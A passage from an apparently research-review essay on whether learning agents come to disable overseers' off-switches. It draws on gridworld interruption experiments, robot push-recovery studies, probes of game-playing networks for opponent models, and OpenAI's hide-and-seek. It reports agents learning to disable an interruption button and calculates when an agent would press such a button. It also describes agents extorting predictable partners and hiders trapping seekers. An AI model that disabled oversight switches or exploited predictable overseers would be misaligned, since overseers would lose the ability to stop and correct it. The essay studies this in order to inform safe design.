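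These supervisors all follow fixed rules, but Leike and colleagues also built an opponent that adapts. In their "friend or foe" environment, the agent picks one of two boxes, only one of which contains a reward. In one room, a simulated foe predicts the agent's next choice from its past choices and puts the reward in the other box. The agent does best by choosing at random, which finds the reward half the time. A2C did nearly as well as possible, although its network had no memory for tracking the foe.

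Rainbow found an odder solution. It kept walking into a wall until one of its random exploratory moves sent it left or right. This worked reasonably well until the training schedule had nearly eliminated those moves. By choosing at random, an agent can limit its losses to an adaptive opponent without modeling that opponent, much as the controllers designed against a worst-case push limit theirs. To succeed more than half the time, the agent would have to predict the foe.

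### Training an agent to leave the switch alone

Designers can also change the agent's training objective. In *PARENTING*, Frye and Feige (2019) trained an agent on a simulated parent's preferences instead of a reward. The parent was a program with its own safe policy. The agent asked the parent to choose between two actions or two recorded clips, and learned to predict the preferred action and take it. After 50 such questions in the off-switch environment, the agent did not press the button in any of 100 repetitions of the experiment.

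They gave the agent the same number of questions in an absent-supervisor environment, kept the supervisor present throughout, and then removed her. The agent never stepped on the yellow tile in 100 repetitions, though in four of them her absence confused it enough that it walked into a wall. Because the parent gave no feedback on unsupervised behaviour, the agent could not learn that unsupervised shortcuts were rewarded. The method works by training the agent on information about what a person would approve of, the kind of information it would not get under the ignorance proposals.

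Elliott Thornley's remedy, which trains agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, needs less information about people. Thorstad describes a 2026 experiment in which Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues tested it in gridworlds. They measured whether an agent chose each possible run length equally often, and how much reward it collected within each length. As its name suggests, their Discounted Reward for Same-Length Histories gives an agent less reward when it keeps choosing the same length.

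The trained agents scored close to the maximum on both measures. Such an agent has no reason to press a button just to extend its run, whether an overseer or a flat battery would otherwise end it sooner. However, it may still press the button half the time, so this training is not enough for an overseer who wants the button left alone every time.

### Switches that nobody used during training

Riedl and Harrison tested whether an agent has to experience interruptions before it will act against them. Their grid contains a blue cell, where the agent earns 10 points a step, and a red cell with a button. Every other cell costs 1 point a step. A simulated operator walks around a fixed circuit and presses the button each time it reaches the red cell. The agent then loses control of its body, which moves away from the blue cell in a random direction until the operator leaves the button. If the agent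 goes to the red cell, it can choose an action that permanently disables the button. The agent learns by table-based Q-learning, over 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps each.

When the operator never pressed the button, the agent learned to walk to the blue cell and stay there, earning 9,967 points a trial. When the operator started pressing the button only after training, the agent's score fell to 5,655, but it never disabled the button. When the operator pressed the button during training, the agent learned to disable it before going to the blue cell, and earned 9,945 points.

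An agent loses 11 points for each step it spends away from the blue cell. The agent that had never experienced button presses lost about 390 steps to the 50 presses in a trial, though disabling the button takes only 2. It had never lost reward to the button in training, so any random visit to disable it had only wasted time.

Overrides should not affect what a Q-learning agent learns if its record shows the actions its body carried out. Riedl and Harrison's agent learned to disable the button, which suggests that the operator's control was recorded as an event in the environment.

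Their remedy was to keep the agent from learning that an interruption could reduce its reward. When someone presses the modified button, the agent starts receiving input from a simulated copy of its surroundings, and its commands go to a simulated body. It continues to earn reward in the simulation while the operator controls the real machine. After the operator releases the button, a copy of the agent that no longer learns drives the real machine back to a state with the highest reward. The learning agent then regains control.

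With this arrangement, the agent left the button alone and scored 9,967 points by its own count, although the real machine spent 263 steps away from the blue cell or on its way back. Without the careful return, the agent lost some reward after each press, and in one variant of the grid it disabled the button every time. Riedl and Harrison have no proof that the full method always works. They note that the agent could learn to avoid interruptions if the simulation is harder than the real task, or to seek them out if it is easier. The method also fails if the agent can inspect or change the circuits that switch its inputs. The agent can know about the operator, but it must not know how much reward it loses from a press.

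An agent that keeps a table of values learns to avoid interruptions only if it has lost reward to them. Each pair of state and action has its own entry, and entries affect one another only through steps the agent has taken between them. If nobody stops the agent during training, it gets the same data as an agent in a world where the button does nothing, so it ends up with the same table. In the off-switch corridor, it will value the direct route at 42 and the detour at 38.

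The agent must also have found the button. Langlois and Everitt's Q-learner makes a random move one time in ten, so it makes any particular wrong move with a probability of 0.025. Once the agent has settled on a route, it will reach a button two wrong moves away about once in 1,600 attempts, and one four wrong moves away about once in 2.6 million. Riedl and Harrison similarly note that their agent would take much longer to discover the benefit of disabling a more distant button. An overseer can make this discovery less likely by putting the switch where the agent has no other reason to go.

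### Learning from similar setbacks

A neural network uses the same weights for every state, so experience in one place also changes its estimates for places that look similar. Suppose engineers train an agent without any overseer, on many grids where patches of mud trap it half the time and a lever drains the mud. They then put it in the off-switch corridor, where the interruption tile looks a bit like mud and the button looks a bit like a lever. The agent might press the button on its first visit, even though no person has ever interrupted it.

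We can calculate how much it would need to carry over. Let p be the chance of a freeze implied by the network's estimates, and q the chance that the button would prevent one. In the original layout, the direct route is worth 42 − 142p, and the route by the button is worth 38 − 142p(1 − q). The button is the better choice when

$$p\,q>\frac{4}{142}\approx 0.028$$

If the agent estimates a 5 per cent chance that the tile will freeze it, one tenth of the rate it experienced with mud, and a 60 per cent chance that the button will help, pq is 0.03, which is enough for it to press the button. A faint resemblance to mud could therefore be enough, because the detour sets the agent back far less than a freeze. This assumes that the network combines its estimates as consistently as the formula does, which training doesn't guarantee.

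Some experiments suggest that small networks transfer very little of what they learn to new environments. Leike and colleagues trained A2C and Rainbow to cross a bridge over a lava lake, and then moved the bridge by one cell. Both agents had learned to solve the training grid, but in the new one Rainbow averaged −72.5 points and A2C −78.5. Some ran straight at the lava, and others pushed against the same wall for a whole episode. An agent that fails when a bridge moves by one cell is unlikely to recognize an unfamiliar off-switch. But these agents had trained on only one layout, and Leike and colleagues point out that training on many variants would have made the test much easier.

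Frye and Feige found that training on more layouts does help in a different task. Their agent had to reach a goal without pushing a box into a position from which it couldn't be moved back. They trained it on 0, 20 or 40 layouts before giving it ten new ones. The more layouts it had trained on, the fewer questions it asked its simulated parent before it solved the new ones safely. If careful behaviour can transfer in this way, a habit of removing obstacles might too.

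Language models bring much broader experience to a gridworld. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) placed four models in text versions of Leike and colleagues' environments, with a limit of 50 steps and no training on the task. The prompts did not explain the goal, the rewards or the safety issue. In the off-switch environment, Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged 41.27 on the hidden score, close to the 42 points of a direct route. It appeared to accept interruption, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile, shown as the letter I, for an item to collect. After the tile froze it, it concluded that the item "must have been picked up".

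GPT-4.1-mini scored about −46 on both measures, close to the lowest possible score, so it rarely reached the goal. Its failure to use the button is therefore weak evidence of whether it would have avoided an interruption it understood. None of the models could learn from earlier episodes, so the experiment doesn't test whether they would act against a switch after losing reward because of it.

A better test would train agents on many grids with ordinary hazards they can remove, but no overseer's switch, and then count how often they disable a switch in unseen grids. There appears to be no published gridworld experiment of this kind, although one may exist under another name. Many gridworld studies use a single layout. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), for example, calls this a standard simplification and leaves transfer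 to new layouts for later work. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains agents on a few layouts and tests them on unseen ones, but does not study interruption. Cullen and colleagues aim to make neutrality about run length generalize, which is a different question from whether a habit of removing obstacles extends to an overseer's switch.

The test would also need a comparison group trained with hazards it could not remove, because agents sometimes step on buttons by accident. If the agents that had learned to remove hazards disabled the new switch more often than the comparison group, experience with ordinary obstacles would be enough to teach a system to act against an overseer it had never encountered. If both groups disabled it equally often, an overseer could place more trust in a switch not used during training, at least with that kind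 of learner.

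## Robots tested against pushes and obstruction

The gridworld agents acted against a switch only after many episodes of lost reward. Robots often have to respond within seconds to interference such as a shove or a jammed finger, and sometimes it is a kind that was absent from their training. Engineers can program the response by hand, as with the running total that cancels a steady push. Many recent controllers are neural networks that learn the response in simulations, which typically contain a body, a floor and some forces, but no people.

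### Training across many simulated worlds

A simulator never matches a real robot exactly. Its floor may be too slippery or its motors too quick, so a network that does well in simulation can fail on the real machine. Domain randomization deals with this by changing the simulator's settings from one episode to the next. If λ stands for the settings, such as friction and mass, and P for the range they come from, training looks for the policy π with the highest average

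$$\mathbb{E}_{\lambda\sim P}\big[\text{total reward of }\pi\text{ in world }\lambda\big]$$

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, used the method to train an object detector on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. The detector located real objects to within 1.5 cm, even when other objects partly hid them. The researchers reasoned that, with enough variety in training, the real world may be just one more variation for the network. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) extended the idea to physics, using a real arm that pushed a puck to a target on a table.

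Although the range P contains no people, it may contain things that affect the robot in the same way. Suppose engineers train the warehouse robot on floors that pull it sideways at up to 3 cm per second, with a new pull in each episode. If the supervisor then leans on it hard enough to move it at 2 cm per second, the effect is the same as that of a floor in the training range. A network that sees only its current position can't work out how strong the pull is, but one with memory can, by recording its drift much as the running total does. Designers often give randomized policies such a memory, according to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), and these policies have adapted well to real machines with no further training.

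### Training against an opponent

In domain randomization, designers choose the ranges of variation and may leave out conditions that would make the robot fail. Adversarial training has a second learner choose the disturbances instead. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained a "protagonist" to do a task and an "adversary" to push it off balance. At each step, the adversary's reward is the negative of the protagonist's. The two take turns learning, with one held fixed while the other trains. Pinto and colleagues present this as a version of H-infinity control that uses neural networks in place of equations that engineers can rarely solve for complicated machines.

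The tests used five simulated bodies, including a pole balanced on a cart, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. The adversary could push only at certain points, such as the walker's feet. For example, when the cart was moving fast with its pole upright, the adversary learned to push in the direction the cart was already going, so that the pole would fall unless the cart sped up even more. A push the other way would have been easier to handle, because the cart could simply slow down.

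Working in simulation, Pinto and colleagues trained 50 protagonists for each body with an adversary and 50 without one. When tested without pushes, the best adversarially trained walker scored 5,854, compared with 5,418 for the best one trained without an adversary. For a two-legged "half-cheetah", the best scores were 5,444 and 5,093, and on the other three bodies they were about equal. The adversarially trained policies held up better when a new adversary learned to attack them, and also when the experimenters changed the mass or the friction, which had stayed constant during training.

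*Taming the Adversary* (2026) describes how the method can fail when the adversary learns faster than the protagonist and pushes so hard that training becomes unstable.

Pinto and colleagues compare the simplest kind of adversary, which has the same controls as the protagonist, to a driving instructor who fights a student for control of a car with two sets of pedals. Training rewards the student for beating the instructor. The protagonist learns from the reward it actually receives, including the effects of pushes, and Langlois and Everitt proved that such a learner can have a reason to avoid interference as well as withstand it. For example, a walker might learn a gait that gives the adversary few good moments to push. The experiments don't separate avoiding pushes from withstanding them.

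### The Rubik's Cube hand

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained a five-fingered robot hand to manipulate the cube, using randomized simulation and a cruder adversary. An ordinary program works out which faces to turn, so the network only had to learn how to handle the cube. It trained entirely in simulation, for the equivalent of roughly 13,000 years.

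The network that moves the fingers takes inputs describing the fingertips, the cube, and how the cube should be turned next. A separate network converts camera images of the real cube into the cube's position and angles, and the network that moves the fingers never receives the images. Neither its inputs nor its training data contain people, so it is ignorant of them in at least two of the four senses.

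OpenAI randomized the friction, size and mass of the parts, the stiffness of the joints, the slack in the motors, the delay before commands took effect, and the noise in the measurements. The ranges started at values measured on the real hand. The program automatically widened a range when the network did well enough at its edge, say with the heaviest cube so far, and narrowed it when the network did badly. By the end of training, the cube's mass ranged from 36 to 158 grams, its width from 4.9 to 6.6 cm, and gravity from about 60 to 140 per cent of its real strength.

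The simulation also interfered directly with the hand. At the start of each episode, the program created a small network with random weights, and the simulated hand carried out a blend of the two networks' commands:

$$a=(1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{hand}}+\alpha\,a_{\text{random}}$$

If α is 0.2, the random network supplies one fifth of every command, which amounts to a partial override. The network also pushed and twisted each of the cube's small pieces. OpenAI tried training the adversary to make the robot fail, as Pinto and colleagues had, but found that random networks produced policies that transferred better to unfamiliar simulations.

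OpenAI then gave the real hand a fixed sequence of 43 steps, each of which turned a face or flipped the whole cube. That is as hard as solving a thoroughly scrambled cube. In ten trials, the best policy completed 26.8 steps on average. It got at least halfway in six trials and finished in two. With so few trials, the headline success rate of 20 per cent is very rough, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 3 and 56 per cent. These trials used a cube with built-in sensors that reported the angles of its faces. When the policy had to rely on cameras for the angles as well, it never finished. A policy with hand-picked ranges, which trained for a much shorter time, managed 1.8 steps on average.

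Akkaya and colleagues also interfered with the hand while it worked. They put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together, covered the hand and the cube with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. The hand still completed several turns and flips under each condition, though they did not measure how much worse it did. They point out that the network had never trained on any of these disturbances. The objects were new to it, but a poke is much like the random forces in the simulation, and a glove partly just changes the friction, which the simulation also varied. Tying the fingers was probably the least like anything in its training.

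Akkaya and colleagues tested how the network adapts in 10,000 simulated trials of 50 flips each. The first flip took about 5.6 seconds, and the time per flip eventually settled at around 4 seconds. To see whether the network was learning during the trial, they disturbed it after the 10th and 30th flips. When they erased its memory, the next flip took longer and then the times came down again. The same happened when they suddenly changed the physics, though this also made the hand more likely to drop the cube. When they locked a random joint, failures jumped and then gradually became rarer. The network's weights never changed during these trials, so it must have adjusted through its memory. Hands that had a joint locked partway through never quite caught up with hands that had one locked from the start.

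At the start of a trial, probes trained to read the network's memory could only guess whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, but within seconds they were right more than 80 per cent of the time. Nobody had trained the network to store the cube's size, so this is a clear example of an implicit model. Probes for the cube's mass did little better than chance, probably because mass matters less when the hand moves the cube slowly.

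The probes looked for only four physical quantities. Each random network kept the same weights for a whole episode, so its interference followed a fixed rule that the hand could in principle have learned during the trial, though it is unknown whether it did. If it did, a person who poked the cube in a regular way might also leave a trace in the memory, as a pattern of forces not linked to anyone.

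### Pushing legged robots

Legged robots also need to stay on their feet, and researchers usually measure this ability by pushing them. The effect of a push depends on its impulse, which is its force multiplied by its duration. A push of 300 newtons (N), roughly the weight of a 30 kg load, lasting a tenth of a second has an impulse of 30 newton-seconds (N·s). Dividing the impulse by the robot's mass gives its change in speed, which is about 0.86 metres per second for a 35 kg robot.

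*RecoverFormer* (2026) tested a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with pushes from eight directions. *ADP* (2026) used four directions and also demonstrates repeated pushes on a real robot, but gives no figures for that demonstration. *iGPC* (2026) placed a rail near its humanoid without prescribing how the robot should reach for it. For comparison, *Online iLQR-MPC with Whole-Body Control for Robust Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) tested a controller that plans with hand-written equations and learns nothing.

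| Work | Push | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *RecoverFormer* | Up to 100 N for 0.1 s (10 N·s) | Recovered every time |
| *RecoverFormer* | 250–300 N for 0.1 s (25–30 N·s) | Recovered in over 68% of trials |
| *ADP* | One standard push, four directions | Recovered in 91.4% of trials |
| *ADP* | Up to 115.5 N·s | Recovered in over 80% of trials |
| *iGPC* | Speed change of 2.5–3.0 m/s | Fell in 17.19% of trials with the rail; a legs-only controller fell in 40.43% |
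| *Online iLQR-MPC with Whole-Body Control for Robust Humanoid Locomotion* | 0.12 s while walking slowly | Withstood 245 N forward, 175 N from the left, 80 N from the right |

These figures can't be used to rank the robots, because the robots and the definitions of a fall differ. But they show that learned controllers, like hand-designed ones, fail if a person pushes hard enough. A person may also find a direction in which the robot resists pushes less well. The controller with hand-written equations tolerated less than half as much force from the right as from the left. The two-legged robot in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) took more than 300 pushes, and generally coped worse with those from the front than with those from the back or sides. In *LocoWM* (2026), all the controllers kept hold of a payload better under sideways pushes than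 under pushes from the front or back.

The rail result is the most relevant to neutralizing interference, because the robot used a nearby object to withstand a push. A simulated Unitree H1-2 in *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026) similarly braced itself with its hands when the force reached 300 N. Both robots are still compensating, since they reach out in response to a push. But the humanoid with the rail was pushed twice per trial, and a robot that kept its grip after the first push would be better prepared for the second.

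Tests on real robots tend to have fewer numerical results. In *GPO* (2026), researchers trained a four-legged Unitree Go2 in simulation, then hit it from the side with a dropped 5 kg dumbbell and thrown basketballs, and pressed down on it as it walked. The robot regained its balance, though its training had included none of these disturbances. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026), another four-legged robot received three increasingly hard kicks to the body, which stood in for a fall, a collision or an outside force.

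Designers can also train a robot to give way. In *CompliantBot* (2026), a real humanoid steps along with a person who pulls it hard rather than resisting. The humanoid in *CompliantWBC* (2026) kept its balance under large pushes while walking, and its wrists gave way when an operator handed it a bar weighing 100 N. *SAC-Loco* (2025), a controller for four-legged robots, gives way to outside forces by an adjustable amount but is also built to survive sudden large impacts. The training objective makes these robots give way, and it would make them give way to a snagged rope as well.

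### Robots that act before contact

A few robots avoid interference before it happens. In *REBot* (2025), researchers poked a robot with sticks, threw balls at it and kicked at it. It changed its route to avoid a slow stick and dodged a fast one by reflex. The humanoid in *BARE* (2026) dodges projectiles aimed at different parts of its body. Its network receives the object's position and motion relative to the robot, as well as the risk of collision for each body part. Training penalized the robot for contact and for letting objects get too close.

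A robot can therefore anticipate a kick by treating the foot as a fast-moving object, without any concept of a person. But BARE's training rewarded evasion directly, so the robot didn't discover on its own that being hit would hinder another goal.

Robots can also learn avoidance from human examples. *HABIT* (2026) describes a waste-sorting robot that learned from recordings of human operators controlling it. At first the operators paused when a person came near, and the trained robot often collided with the person. After the operators were told to retreat, the robot learned to retreat too. In the simulated homes of *Tripwire* (2026), a robot is supposed to wait or take another path when a person blocks its route. Taking another path is a form of avoidance that the designers asked for.

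No published experiment appears to show a robot learning to disable or remove the source of a push without being trained to do so. The tests could hardly have found this, because a typical simulation applies the force directly to the robot's torso, without a pusher that the robot could block or disable. The robots also had nothing like the breakable button in Riedl and Harrison's grid. The absence of such behaviour is therefore very weak evidence about what they would learn if the pusher were in the simulation and within reach.

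### Reading a push as a correction

Most of this work assumes that the robot's task is right and the push is a nuisance. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) argue in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* that people often push a robot because it is doing something wrong. In their example, an arm carries a mug so high above a table that a fall would break it, and a person pushes the arm down. Impedance control, a common method, makes the arm behave like a spring around its planned path. The arm gives way but returns to its old height when she lets go, so she has to keep pushing until the task is over.

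Bajcsy and colleagues instead treat the push as evidence about what the robot should be aiming for. The robot scores each path by adding up features, such as height above the table, with a weight on each. When someone pushes, the robot estimates the whole path that the person would have preferred, ξ_H, and compares it with its own plan, ξ_R. It then updates its weights:

$$\hat\theta_{t+1}=\hat\theta_t+\alpha\,\big[\Phi(\xi_H)-\Phi(\xi_R)\big]$$

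Here Φ gives the total of each feature along a path and α sets the size of the update. If the planned path has a height total of 8, the corrected path has 5, and α is 0.1, the weight on height falls by 0.3. The robot then favours a lower path when it next plans, and it stays lower after the person lets go.

The experiment involved ten people from the Berkeley community, all with technical backgrounds, and a seven-jointed JACO2 arm that carried a cup. The arm started each task with the wrong objective, which made it tilt the cup, carry it too high, or carry it over a laptop. Participants saw the path that the experimenters wanted and had to get the arm to follow it with as little pushing as possible. Each person tried every task twice with the learning robot and twice with ordinary impedance control, and the order of the two methods varied.

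People pushed the learning robot with less force and for less time, and its arm came closer to the desired path. All three differences were highly significant. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether each robot understood what they wanted, giving the learning robot 5.1 on average and the other one 1.7. They found neither robot easier to predict. The study was small, and the experimenters had supplied the right features in advance, so the robot never had to work out what kinds of things a person might care about.

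*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), a longer follow-up, deals with clumsy corrections. Someone who pushes the robot's arm down may also tilt the mug by accident, and the robot would then learn that she likes it tilted. To prevent this, the robot updates only the feature that best matches the push.

The learning robot relies on a minimal concept of a person. Its update rule assumes that whoever applies the force knows the true objective and pushes roughly in line with it. The rule doesn't check this, so if the mug caught on a curtain, the arm would treat the tug as a person's correction. Keeping the robot ignorant of people would require dropping this assumption, and the arm would then go back to lifting the mug too high whenever the person let go.

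## What game-playing networks learn about other players

Bajcsy and colleagues' arm treats a push as a person's correction because its designers wrote that assumption into its update rule. A network might also learn to represent the people or agents around it without being designed to, because doing so helps it win or predict. If this happens easily, the ignorance argument loses its premise that a system kept from people cannot represent them. Games are a good test of this, since a network can train on other players' moves without any description of the players.

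### Finding a board inside a network

A probe can reveal what a network has learned to encode, as one did with the size of the cube in OpenAI's robot hand. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used probes on Othello-GPT, a small language model they trained on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board, and each move flips the opposing discs that it traps in a line. Each training game was a list of squares in order of play, and the network learned to predict the next square. The researchers gave it neither the rules nor the state of the board.

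The trained network's first choice was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Memorization doesn't explain this. Li and colleagues also trained the network on data that excluded every game beginning with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, and it still made illegal predictions only 0.02 per cent of the time when tested on a set that included such games.

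They then trained probes to find out whether the network kept track of the board. After each move, the activity in one layer of the network is a list of 512 numbers, x. The simplest probe multiplies x by a table of weights W and converts the result into probabilities that a given square is empty, black or white:

$$p=\mathrm{softmax}(Wx)$$

These linear probes got at least 20 per cent of the squares wrong. Slightly more complex probes, with two layers, got as few as 1.7 per cent wrong. A flexible probe might compute the board by itself from traces of the moves, so Li and colleagues also tested both kinds of probe on a network with random weights. Both got about a quarter of the squares wrong, so the two-layer probes' accuracy on the trained network must have come mostly from what that network had learned.

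*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later found that linear probes work well if they classify discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of black or white. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the Othello test on seven language models and found that all of them encoded the board.

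Still, a network can contain information it never uses. To test whether Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board, Li and colleagues changed the network's internal activity until the probe's output showed one disc flipped or one square changed, and then checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors per position on average, compared with 2.68 without the change. The method worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce. Othello-GPT therefore uses its representation of the board to predict moves.

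Nobody has found a representation of an opponent in the network, and its training did little to encourage one. A program generated the training games at random, so there were no players whose habits could help predict the next move.

### Estimating a player's strength

Human games are different because the next move depends partly on who is playing. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained networks on the text of 16 million chess games that people played on the website Lichess. The larger network made legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time and won 64 per cent of its games against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish. A linear probe recovered the contents of 99.6 per cent of the squares.

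Karvonen also probed for the players' strength. The networks never received the players' Elo ratings, which rise with wins and fall with losses. A probe used the network's activity between turns 25 and 35 to tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050, and it was right 90.5 per cent of the time. A probe of a network with random weights was right 69.3 per cent of the time, so some of the signal was easy to read from the moves alone, and training added the rest.

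The network also uses this information. Karvonen averaged its activity over 2,000 games between strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games between weak players, and called the difference a skill vector. Adding this vector to the network's activity should make it predict stronger moves, and subtracting it should make it predict weaker ones. The larger network's win rates against Stockfish, each measured over 5,000 games, were consistent with this.

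| Starting position | Unchanged | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Karvonen suggests that after 20 random moves the network may predict the rest of the game as if the players were weak, and that adding the vector partly corrects this. The vector could represent the quality of the moves rather than anything about the players, since the network processes only one game at a time and can predict moves without separating the two. Either way, the network extracted information about human ability from records that contained only moves. This is an example of what Kumar and Garrabrant called implicit human models. People chose every move in the chess records, which a designer might overlook.

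### Is the information really there, and does the network use it?

One way a probe can mislead is by finding only what anyone could read from the game record. *IRumAI* (2026) describes a rummy-playing network trained by reinforcement learning and a probe that predicts the opponent's hidden cards from the network's activity. The paper compared the probe with simple card counting, which treats every card of unknown location as equally likely to be in the opponent's hand. The probe's 13 most likely cards contained 9.9 percentage points more of the opponent's actual hand than card counting's did. The network had probably picked up clues from which cards the opponent took and discarded.

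A stricter comparison uses a predictor that can also learn. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) trained such a predictor on the visible features of a game and compared it with a probe of a language model playing that game. The predictor identified the opponent's strategy nearly as well as the probe did, so the probe's success on strategy is weak evidence about the language model. But the predictor could only guess at the opponent's type, while the probe did much better than chance, so the language model had inferred something that the visible features didn't directly show.

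The other problem is that even if the rummy probe gets a good result, the network may not use what the probe finds to pick its cards. In a game, if an experimenter changes a network's activity and the network makes a different move, the other player responds differently and the rest of the game changes too. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore lets play continue after each intervention.

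### Learning about a partner without a description

Othello-GPT and the chess network only predicted moves. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, studied agents that act alongside others. They used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks make and serve soup in a small shared kitchen. The agent's partner was a program that might be quick at preparing ingredients and slow at serving, or the reverse. The agent had a memory and could decide which job its partner did. It earned reward for soup, and its input did not include the partner's speed.

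Probes of the agent's memory could not determine the partner's speed at the start of a game, but they became more accurate as the game went on. When the experimenters swapped in a partner with the opposite strengths halfway through, soup production recovered as the agent reassigned the jobs. The agent had not encountered the test partners' speeds in training.

Mon-Williams and colleagues also trained agents with the same variety of partners but without the power to assign jobs. These agents' memories contained much less information about the partner's speed, less even than the memories of agents that had trained with only one partner. Without that power, the agents had no use for the information, so training did little to make them keep it. This suggests that a system is more likely to develop a model of an overseer if its behaviour can change what she does. If she stops the system at fixed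 times, whatever it does, it has little to learn about her beyond the timetable.

They also tested a "blind" version that could observe only its own square and what it was holding. It delivered 9.43 soups per game, compared with 5.8 for a blind agent trained with one partner and 1.08 for an agent without memory. They conclude that this agent modelled its partners too. The scores are weaker evidence than the probes, because an agent might do well just by taking over whichever job seemed to be falling behind.

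*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports similar adaptation between competitors. Its agents played 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting always scores higher in a single round, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Half of an agent's games were against a simple program defined by five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The other half were against another learning agent, and the agent was not told which kind of opponent it had. In tests against fixed strategies, an agent trained against the simple programs identified its opponent's strategy and switched to the best response within a single game.

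The warehouse agent could do something similar. Suppose that one of two supervisors is on duty each shift, with equal probability. The strict one freezes the agent on 80 per cent of its trips outside, and the lenient one on 20 per cent. An agent without memory still expects 0.5 from a trip and 0.6 from sorting, so over a shift of ten jobs it stays indoors and earns 6. An agent with memory can try one trip first. If the trip succeeds, the probability that the lenient supervisor is on duty rises to 0.8, and another trip is worth

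$$0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68$$

so it keeps going out. If the agent freezes, another trip is worth only 0.32, and it sorts for the rest of the shift. It earns 0.5 + 9 × (0.5 × 0.68 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 6.26 on average. Its memory now holds information about which person is watching, although its inputs include neither of them.

Weis and colleagues trained a new agent against a frozen copy of an agent that adapts during play. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, getting it to cooperate more than was fair. This took only repeated games and reward, and it worked because the frozen agent adapted predictably. Overseers who adjust their interventions predictably might be exploited in the same way, though the experiment had no human players.

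Engineers can also deliberately build in such a model. *StratFormer* (2026) trains one part of its network to predict the opponent's actions. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which agents that modelled other agents' mental states beat agents that didn't, but did worse than agents that received the true states. It also warns that playing well does not prove that a model has inferred its opponent's changing state.

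### Hide-and-seek

In the clearest case of agents learning to take away what others would use against them, their only incentive to do so was to avoid losing. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes an OpenAI experiment in which one to three hiders played against one to three seekers in a simulated physical world with walls, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. An agent could move, grab a nearby object, or lock an object in place so that only its own team could unlock it. Each agent's input listed the position and velocity of the objects and agents in view, along with each agent's team, so a hider's input described a seeker as another moving item in a list.

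A game lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers could not move and nobody earned any reward. After that, the hiders earned 1 point per step if all of them were hidden and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers earned the opposite. Hiders who stayed hidden finished with 144 points, while hiders whose shelter failed halfway through the remaining time, and who then stayed in view, finished with 0. Agents also lost points for straying too far from the play area. They received no reward for touching boxes or ramps.

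Both teams learned by playing each other, and their strategies developed in six stages.

| Stage | Team | What the agents learned | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Both | Crude pursuit and escape | Early in training |
| Fort building | Hiders | Push boxes together or against walls, and lock them | About 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers | Move a ramp to the fort and jump in | About 100 million |
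| Ramp defence | Hiders | Drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there | About 110 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers | Climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the fort | About 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders | Lock every box before building the fort | Later still |

Box surfing relied on a quirk of the simulation that let agents push themselves along while standing on a box they were holding. It surprised Baker and colleagues, who had expected ramp defence to be the last stage.

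In ramp defence, the hiders disable the seekers' ramps before the seekers can move. In a simpler layout where agents could not lock ramps, the hiders pulled the ramp into their room before blocking the doors. The hiders could have learned this by trial and error, without foresight, as Riedl and Harrison's agent learned to disable its operator's button. Baker and colleagues tested the trained agents on counting, memory and building, so their results don't show whether the hiders' networks predicted what the seekers would do.

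In one variant, the hiders disabled the seekers themselves, not just tools. The seekers earned points for collecting food, the hiders lost the same number, and staying out of sight no longer mattered. Baker and colleagues hoped that the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and trapped them there with long boxes. The hiders needed no concept of a person or a mind to stop the interference at its source, because a trapped seeker can't collect food, whatever it might be planning.

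These strategies took a great deal of training and did not always appear. With fixed starting positions and no walls, only two stages emerged. Training runs that learned from smaller batches of data never converged. The critic normally saw the whole world, and when it was limited to what the agents could see, the hiders never reached ramp defence with the same computing budget. An AI facing an overseer's new tool for the first time would also lack the practice these agents gained over millions of games. Hiders from the fort-building stage had no defence against a seeker with a ramp, because no seeker had yet used one.

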